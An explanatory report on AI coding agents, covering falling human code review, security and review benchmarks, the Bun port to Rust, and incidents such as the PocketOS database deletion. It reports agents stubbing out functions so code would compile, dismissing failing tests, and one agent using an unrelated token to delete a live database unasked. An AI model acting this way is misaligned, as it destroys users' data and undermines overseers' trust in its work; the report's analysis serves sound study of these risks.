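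In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

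The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but even this figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. The gain from adopting AI was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. The smaller gain in older repositories is consistent with METR's early result on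 mature projects.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled and reviewers could not keep up.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
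| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total grew too. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, so reviewers had not become lazier. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, which may or may not have involved careful reading.

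Even so, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate was roughly stable, though it fell by six points. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

This is encouraging for a company that wants to review less, but the revert figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts all pull requests that undo earlier changes, whether or not those changes were reviewed. If the company let its safest changes skip review, reverts could stay flat even if the other changes still needed it. The company also introduced automatic approval late in the study, which left little time for faults to appear.

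Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it came from a small number of people who submit a lot of code.

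### Much more code, slightly more software

A pull request is useful to customers only after somebody releases the software and they start using it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of the extra coding leads to software that is released and used. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because a control group from the same year might have included people who were privately using AI.

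The three generations of tools studied were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. Adopting all three raised the number of commits by an estimated 180%, but the number of releases by only an estimated 30%.

| Activity | Multiple after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
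| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of software production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. More code is of little use if nobody has time to review it, integrate it and prepare a release. The model's elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, a stage's output is:

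output = (0.5 × *A*^−3 + 0.5 × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but it illustrates how a 17-fold rise in code could lead to so few extra releases.

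Some of the gap may have simpler causes. A project that releases once a month can put three times as many changes into each release without releasing more often. An agent may also write far more lines than the job needs.

Demirer and colleagues looked for effects on users in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps had generally increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. These figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, and a useful bug fix in an existing program may not attract new users.

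Under the model, companies have a strong reason to remove human review because it is one of the stages that limit output. But the model includes reviewers only as a constraint on production, and the study did not measure how many faults they stopped. The model can therefore estimate what a company might gain by skipping review, but not what the company would risk.

### What companies mean by AI-written code

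Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The figure is self-reported, and it doesn't measure how much of that code a person read before the merge or how often the code caused trouble afterwards.

A company can have AI write most of its code and still have people review most of that code, as one company in He and colleagues' study did. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, and 68% of all pull requests had a human review. Even if people reviewed all of the 10% that AI had not written, they must also have reviewed 58 of every 90 AI-written ones, or about 64%.

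Claims about productivity need similar caution. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% boost in productivity. They may have been right, but the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The port of Bun in May 2026 is one of the most ambitious agent-written projects to have reached users. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of its Zig code into another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. He switched mainly because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who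 used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic had an interest in the project's success.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of Rust, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The work would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

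The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, without sleeping, to read them all in 11 days. He compared many of them with the Zig originals, but mostly he supervised the process, checking whether the reviewing agents were catching differences and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents began substituting empty functions for ones that did not compile. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem went away within hours.

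Bun's existing tests made this possible. People had written them in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could run the tests after each repair, and before merging the change, Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped or deleted. The agents could also consult the old program's source code when the right behaviour was unclear. Agents on ProgramBench had neither advantage, and none fully rebuilt a program. A company asking for a new feature has no old version to compare it with and may not have tests for it yet.

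The tests still missed some faults. By July, Bun's developers had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. In one case, a line of code both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but the Rust compiler keeps the equivalent only in the version developers use for debugging and removes it from the version that goes to users. As a result, automatic page reloading failed in certain projects, though it worked in the debugging version.

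Another fault came from a placeholder an agent had left in the code with a note to replace it later. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. A person reading the file might have noticed the note, but a test would have exposed the problem only if it used a very large project.

After the merge, Sumner released the port in stages, first to people who had opted into test versions and, from 17 June, to users of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Willison confirmed that Claude Code included the port by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Bun's developers ran 11 rounds of AI security review and continuously fed the program's parsers generated input, which led to around 15 further pull requests, all reviewed by people. Bun (2026) published the first numbered release in Rust,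 version 1.4, on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. The cloud company Prisma found that the port worked better than the stable release under the conditions it cared about, but cautioned that people still had to review the translated code and audit the parts marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler cannot guarantee that the program uses memory correctly.

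## Whether automated checks can replace human review

Bun's port relied largely on existing tests and AI review. A company that shipped ordinary changes without human review would rely on the same two kinds of check, but its tests would usually be weaker, and agents would have written many of them. How well these checks protected the company would depend on which faults the tests and review agents caught.

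### Working code that is open to attack

Tests easily miss security flaws, because a program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) gives an example from a Java application that imports archives its users upload. The agent has to rewrite the file that reads them. Each entry is in YAML, a text format for structured data. YAML can contain tags that name a Java class, and a loader with default settings creates an object of whatever class the tag names. An attacker could upload an entry with a carefully chosen tag and, in the worst case, run commands on the server.

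The model Kimi K3 used the default loader. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had written 33 checks of its own, and had found and fixed a fault in how the code handled corrupt archives. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe loader, and their code passed both sets of tests. Someone who imported only ordinary archives would see no difference between the safe and unsafe versions.

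### Grading function and security together

Several benchmarks test the same code for both function and security. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of a web application, in 392 tasks that combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The grader then attacks the finished application from outside, as *MACGen* (2026) describes. One score counts only code that works and withstands the attacks. Of the 11 models in the original study, even the leading ones rarely produced such code.

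Agents usually change existing software, so later benchmarks use real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, which takes its tasks from places where human programmers had written vulnerable code, in projects that average more than 200,000 lines. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) also gives agents tasks where human programmers had written vulnerable code, but in C and C++ programs.

LSCBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers seven languages and more recent models. It uses 150 vulnerabilities, of which 115 are public and 35 were created by security experts from flaws in their own companies' code. Each one becomes three tasks, in which the agent rewrites a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code must do without mentioning security. The functional tests pass on both the vulnerable and the repaired version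 of the original code, so they can't detect the flaw. The security tests attack the running program, which gives more direct evidence than Kraishan's search for suspicious patterns in merged pull requests.

Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the 450 tasks. Wu and colleagues also reran four of the other models with one extra sentence asking for secure code.

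| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The extra sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and hardly affected how often its code worked, but 47% of its working code still had the flaw.

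These rates do not apply to ordinary changes, because every task involves code where someone had already made a security mistake, and the builders favoured complicated cases. The results also don't show that human review would have been enough, since the original flaws were in real projects. The security tests check for only one known flaw per scenario, so code that passes them may contain others.

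Success rates varied widely by type of flaw. Across all six models, 34.3% of attempts were working and secure when the danger was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. Careful programmers check for these errors wherever they occur. Only 0.7% of attempts were working and secure when the code had to withhold sensitive information, because the instructions did not say which information was sensitive. The extra sentence did little for such cases. A company would have to write down its security rules before an agent could follow them or a test could enforce them.

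Remembering the original code helps models on SWE-bench, but it may have hurt them here. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that some models had reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. Claude Fable 5 did this most often. The surrounding code may also lead an agent to repeat an old mistake, which *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies directly.

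### Why tests can run faulty code and still pass

An agent can write tests as well as code, and the usual measure of such tests is coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Suppose a shop charges $5 for shipping, but nothing on orders of $50 or more. An agent writes this:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

A customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5 by mistake, because the second line should say `>=`. One test with an $80 order and another with a $20 order would both pass and together run every line, giving 100% coverage without detecting the fault. Only a test that checks the price of an order of exactly $50 can detect it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a test can run a changed line without checking what the line does.

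The agent may also have misread the request. It could then write a test that expects a $5 charge on a $50 order. That test would pass now and fail once somebody corrected the code.

Researchers measure how well tests detect faults by planting some in the code, for example by changing `>=` to `>`, and counting how many the tests catch. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) does this for 165 applications, using faulty versions that each break a single requirement. It found that six coding agents could implement specifications they could not test.

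*FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents develop features over several stages, found that an agent's own passing tests were weak evidence that its code would pass the hidden ones. When their own tests failed, agents usually dismissed the failure. The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 stages, the first expectation the agent's code failed to meet was stated explicitly in the specification in 34 cases and followed from the specification or the existing code in the other 26.

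Agents can still write better tests than people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents' tests caught significantly more planted faults than human-written ones. The advantage was largest on small projects, and on large ones Codex only matched the human tests. Some of the advantage came from writing more tests, since Claude Code typically wrote more than seven times as many as people did. Some of the agents' tests were worthless, because they still passed after the researchers replaced the function under test with an empty one. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in merged performance fixes, many of which came with tests that also passed on the old code.

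A company could therefore let agents write its tests, but it would need to judge the tests by how many planted faults they catch. If an agent had misunderstood the request, this would not reveal it, because the tests and the planted faults would both be based on the same wrong idea of correct behaviour.

### How CRBugBench tests review agents

A review agent might notice such a misunderstanding, since it can compare the change with the description and the rest of the project. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark that measures how many bugs review agents find. "Lights-off" means running without people. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and its Copilot tools.

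CRBugBench has 1,800 tasks, 1,000 from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large repositories at one company. Each task is a real pull request with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The bugs come from two sources:

- **Caught before the merge.** A reviewer pointed out the bug in a comment, and the author fixed it. For the open-source tasks, Yang and colleagues started with about 1.4 million comment threads, sampled 8,639 of those that passed simple filters, and had a language model pick out the ones about real bugs. This left 865.
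- **Found after the merge.** Somebody reported the bug later and another pull request fixed it. The researchers looked up which earlier pull request had last changed the repaired lines. A language model then checked whether that pull request had really introduced the bug, and further filtering left 689 pairs.

The final open-source set has roughly equal numbers of each. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable by a reviewer.

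The review agent receives the repository as it was at the time, along with the pull request's title, description and changes. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any comment identifies the known bug. The main measure is recall within five comments:

recall@5 = tasks where one of the first five comments identifies the known bug / all tasks

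| Review agent's model | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the open-source bugs overall, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Opus 4.6, which came out less than six months earlier, found 47.7%.

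Results dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's code. A reviewer could see only 22.8% of the company's bugs from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaved when it ran. The difference in visible bugs explains only about a fifth of the drop. The models' training data may also have included the public projects, but it could not have included the company's code.

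Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents used most of their steps to read and search, and only 8% to run code. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of edit.

Sometimes the author's words misled the models. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both described behaviour that the code did not have. Every model approved the faulty line. This mistake is worrying for a company whose agents write the code, comments and description, because one misunderstanding could end up in all three.

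### Why the results are no contest between agents and people

Yang and colleagues report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and Opus 5 caught 71.9%. But the researchers had sorted the bugs into a group that people caught and a group that people missed. The 50% therefore reflects how many bugs they took from each group and doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. If they had taken 90% of the bugs from the first group, people would have caught 90% and Opus 5 about 78%.

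The separate results are more useful because they allow an estimate of what would happen if a company replaced its reviewers with an agent as good as Opus 5 on open-source code. Suppose reviewers would catch 80 of every 100 bugs. The agent would miss 20.4% of those 80 and 35.8% of the other 20, or about 23 in total, slightly more than the 20 the reviewers would miss. If reviewers would catch only 50 of the 100, the agent would miss about 28, far fewer than the reviewers' 50. The agent and the reviewers would miss the same number if the reviewers caught about 76% of bugs.

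CRBugBench can't show which side of that line a company is on. Nobody knows how many bugs the company's reviewers miss, since some have not been found yet. The calculation also treats all bugs as equally harmful and leaves out the other things reviewers do, such as keeping code maintainable, where people did relatively better than agents.

If people kept reviewing as carefully as before and the agent also reviewed, only about 7 of the 100 bugs would get through in the first case. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are better used alongside people for important changes, and that the evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

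### False alarms

Recall measures only whether a reviewer finds the known bug, so a reviewer that complained about every line would score 100% if comments were unlimited. Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request. At most a few could be about the known bug. The others might have been further bugs, matters of taste or mistakes, and CRBugBench does not count how many were wrong.

How much work a review agent saves depends on its rate of false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug and the agent flags 32 of those 50. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sound changes, people have to look at 127 changes, three-quarters of them without a serious bug. If it flags half of the sound changes, people have to look at 507. In both cases recall is 64%, and 18 changes with serious bugs go live.

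*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. If no human reads the reviewer's comments, the agent that wrote the code has to decide which ones to act on, and an unnecessary repair can break working code.

### People reviewing with AI help

The estimate that a person and an agent together would miss only 7 bugs in 100 assumes that the agent does not change how the person reviews. Yang and colleagues summarise a controlled study in which it did. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews focused on the points those reviews raised. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident in their conclusions.

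The other study they summarise, published in 2025, followed 4,335 pull requests in industry. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant. Pull requests took longer to close on average, though the comments may not have caused the delay.

Review agents have improved quickly since 2025, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. It would have to count the bugs that people and agents find when working together, because adding up their separate results ignores how each affects the other. The records of the company that doubled its pull requests can't replace such a trial, because they don't show whether people who approved a change without a comment had read the code or trusted the AI review.

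### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

The bugs in CRBugBench come from changes made between 2015 and 2026, and people probably wrote most of that code. In an unsupervised system, however, a model would often review code written by another model or by itself. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the author, it will miss the faults that most need catching.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents avoid or repair mistakes in their own changes. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, has 212 tasks from real pull requests that introduced bugs, which were fixed a median of 88 days later. The agent gets only the original request. It succeeds if its code passes both the tests for that request and the tests added with the later fix.

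One task required changing the order of two steps in a Python library. The new order made the library read some data twice, but users often supplied that data in a form that can be read only once. All eleven models missed the problem, although the eventual fix took one line.

On average, the models completed the original request in 60.7% of tasks, but they both completed it and avoided the later bug in only 14.8%. When five of the models were given the human-written code and a description of the bug, they fixed it 91.2% of the time, so the difficulty is mainly in noticing the bug. The 14.8% rate is low partly because the tasks were limited to cases where a human programmer had made the mistake and nobody had caught it before the merge. The later tests may also reject some code that avoids the bug differently from the human fix.

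Patel and colleagues then asked three models to review and repair their finished changes.

| Model | Request completed | Request completed, after self-review | Later bug also avoided | Later bug also avoided, after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 69.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 57.1% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

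These detailed results show that all three models avoided more bugs with review, although review did not help according to the paper's introduction. The models also broke working code in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 6 points on the stricter measure but lost nearly 15 on the original request. A company's tests would catch some of that damage if they checked the behaviour the review had broken.

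A model from a different developer might catch more errors than a fresh session of the model that did the work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code, with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Opus 4.6 and a session of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they found partly different errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer.

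Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because Opus 4.6 did not make them on its own. Song could not confirm that the records of the same-model reviews were unedited, which weakens the comparison further. Neither Song nor Patel and colleagues ran a direct test, which would take faults a model had introduced on its own and give them to that model and to an equally capable one from another developer to review.

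A model's favouritism towards its own work may be less of a problem. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites evidence that models prefer their own writing when they judge its quality, but it found little such preference when models revised their drafts and a program could verify the result.

On CRBugBench, combining reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than combining three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol. One review by Sol caught 65.6% of the bugs from before the merge and 49.0% of those from after it. Combining three reviews by Sol raised these figures to 68.0% and 53.6%, while combining reviews by Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 66.8% and 52.8%.

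LSCBench suggests that models from different developers may add less than expected because they often fail on the same tasks. It tested six models, each from a different developer. If their failures had been independent, then at their observed failure rates all six would have failed to produce working, secure code on about 107 of the 450 tasks. They all failed on 252. Wu and colleagues still see room for a second model to help, because at least one of the six succeeded on 198 tasks, while the best single model succeeded on only 113. These are failures to write secure code, not to review it, and a model may recognise a flaw in someone else's code that it would have written itself. But a company could not assume that its checks were independent just because it had bought its agents from different developers.

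## Incidents in which agents damaged live systems

Tests and review agents check only the code that an agent submits. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted data by running a command or a script it had written, so there was no pull request to review. Most accounts come from people who lost data or from companies defending their products.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. An agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and a cloud company called Railway hosted the database. Crane describes these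 steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login credentials.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk.
3. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could do anything else.
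4. The agent sent one command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

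Railway confirmed that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project. He admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens do not restrict what a program can do within that workspace or project. A narrower token for the web addresses of PocketOS's live service might still have been able to delete the service's storage.

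### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because they date from different times. When Crane posted, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the last three months of records as permanently lost.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the deleted data. Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. He says Railway also keeps off-site backups, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on its website. Crane and Railway had publicly disagreed, so their agreement on the recovery is good evidence that it happened. The evidence that every record came back is mostly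 Railway's own statement.

Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea dates the repair to Sunday evening, so the hour doesn't include the roughly two days that PocketOS's customers had already spent without their recent records.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Much of the press coverage focused on this answer, which Crane calls a written confession.

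The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises skepticism about such details because some came from the chatbot itself. A language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which here included the deletion and Crane's question. The agent might have given much the same answer whatever had led to the command, so the answer is not evidence of its reasons.

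In its answer, the agent admitted to breaking a rule that, as quoted, did not cover what it had done. The rule forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is the program that records a project's history, and deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. Crane's more general point is still sound. He wants limits built into the systems an agent connects to, because written instructions do not restrict its access.

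### A clean-up script that deleted 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged. The files were on the developer's own computer, so no customers lost a service.

The developer had asked the agent to make 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project with a fresh one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another folder on the computer, in this case to the developer's working files.

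According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, the agent wrote a Python script to delete the old copy. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, but the safeguard didn't cover junctions, which are a different kind of pointer to a folder. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files in the folders they pointed to. It deleted 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only the 7,332 in the test copy.

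The script also deleted most of the project's local Git data. Git could still list 7,221 file names but could not restore the files' contents. Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not keeping a copy elsewhere. A copy would have limited the loss but not prevented the deletion.

Other reported deletions also involve small scripting mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted files while running in OpenAI's Codex. The model had tried to change HOME, which stores the location of the user's personal folder, to use a temporary folder instead, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux says this happened mostly when users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a similar loss on a Mac without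 full access, but nobody has verified that report.

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026) describes a worse loss at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, in July 2026. Claude Code was supposed to empty some cache folders, with `$1` standing for the name of each folder. Because of a mistake with quotation marks, the computer filled in `$1` too early, while it was still blank:

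```
rm -rf "$1"/*    # intended: empty the named folder
rm -rf ""/*      # what ran: delete from the top of the disk
```

The blog reports that the society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. The quoting mistake is real, but the blog is less reliable on other points. For instance, it claims that the command gained administrator rights as it ran, but deleting files cannot grant those rights.

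### Replit and Amazon

Replit is a service for building software with the help of an agent. According to Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, Replit's agent destroyed a founder's database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database. Danilchenko's account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Crane's and Railway's accounts of PocketOS.

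Amazon disputes the reported account of a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of its cloud division, AWS, what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. According to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

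Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon also stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It called the interruption brief, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 13 hours.

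The two explanations are compatible, because wide permissions could have let the agent carry out a bad decision. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the incidents were simply user error, but a company might well also require peer review after giving an engineer too much access.

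In March 2026 Amazon called its engineers to a meeting after several outages of its online store. According to the news report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon described the review of its website's availability as "part of normal business". The rule suggests that managers were worried about AI-assisted changes, but it does not show that AI had written the faulty code, or that a person would have written it correctly.

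### Three causes that often occur together

The cases had three causes: faulty code that nobody reviewed, a destructive command that the agent ran directly, and permissions wider than the job required.

| Case | Unreviewed faulty code | Destructive command run directly | Permissions too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No | Yes | Yes, the token covered the whole account |
| 48,000 files | Yes, the clean-up script | Yes, the agent ran the script | Yes, the agent could delete the originals |
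| Replit | Unclear | Apparently | Yes, despite the code freeze |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Unclear | Reportedly | Yes, according to Amazon |
| Amazon's online store | Possibly | Unclear | Unclear |

The clean-up script fits the first two columns because the agent wrote faulty code and ran it immediately. A reviewer who knew about junctions, or a trial run on a folder containing one, could have caught the mistake. At PocketOS, the command worked as Railway had designed it to, so there was no faulty program to find.

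AI developers have also reported agents taking actions they were not authorised to take. Such actions can do more damage when an agent has wide permissions. The usual remedies are restricted permissions and staged releases.

### What a benchmark could have revealed

Ordinary hidden tests could have revealed the fault in the clean-up script, but only if they had included a junction that led out of the test folder. They could also have revealed any faulty code behind the outages at Amazon's store, but only if they had covered the conditions that triggered the faults, and some faults may have appeared only under the load of real customers.

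A benchmark that grades only the finished work might even reward an agent for using a token as the PocketOS agent did. An agent that gets around a credential error with a token it was never meant to use would still pass if the final result is correct. To detect this, the benchmark would have to leave such a token in an unrelated file and record whether the agent used it, much as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does with solutions in a restricted folder.

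Even then, a rare failure would be easy to miss. If an agent did something this destructive once in every 1,000 tasks, a 200-attempt benchmark would have an 82% chance of including no such failure (0.999^200). A company that gave the agent 1,000 tasks a month would have about one a month.

No public benchmark could have revealed the excessive permissions, because they were in the companies' own systems. The broad permissions of Crane's token, the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups were part of how PocketOS and Railway had set up their systems, and the misconfigured role was part of Amazon's setup. A company has to check its own systems for such weaknesses, whatever the agent's score.

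### What case reports cannot give

Case reports show that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often, because none of them includes the number of sessions that ended without trouble. Suppose 20 deletions became public in a year. The published rate would be 1 in 50,000 if agents had worked with access to important data a million times that year, but 1 in 50 million if they had done so a billion times. Without the number of sessions, the reports also cannot show whether agents with higher benchmark scores cause fewer incidents. Popular models will appear in more reports simply because more people use them.

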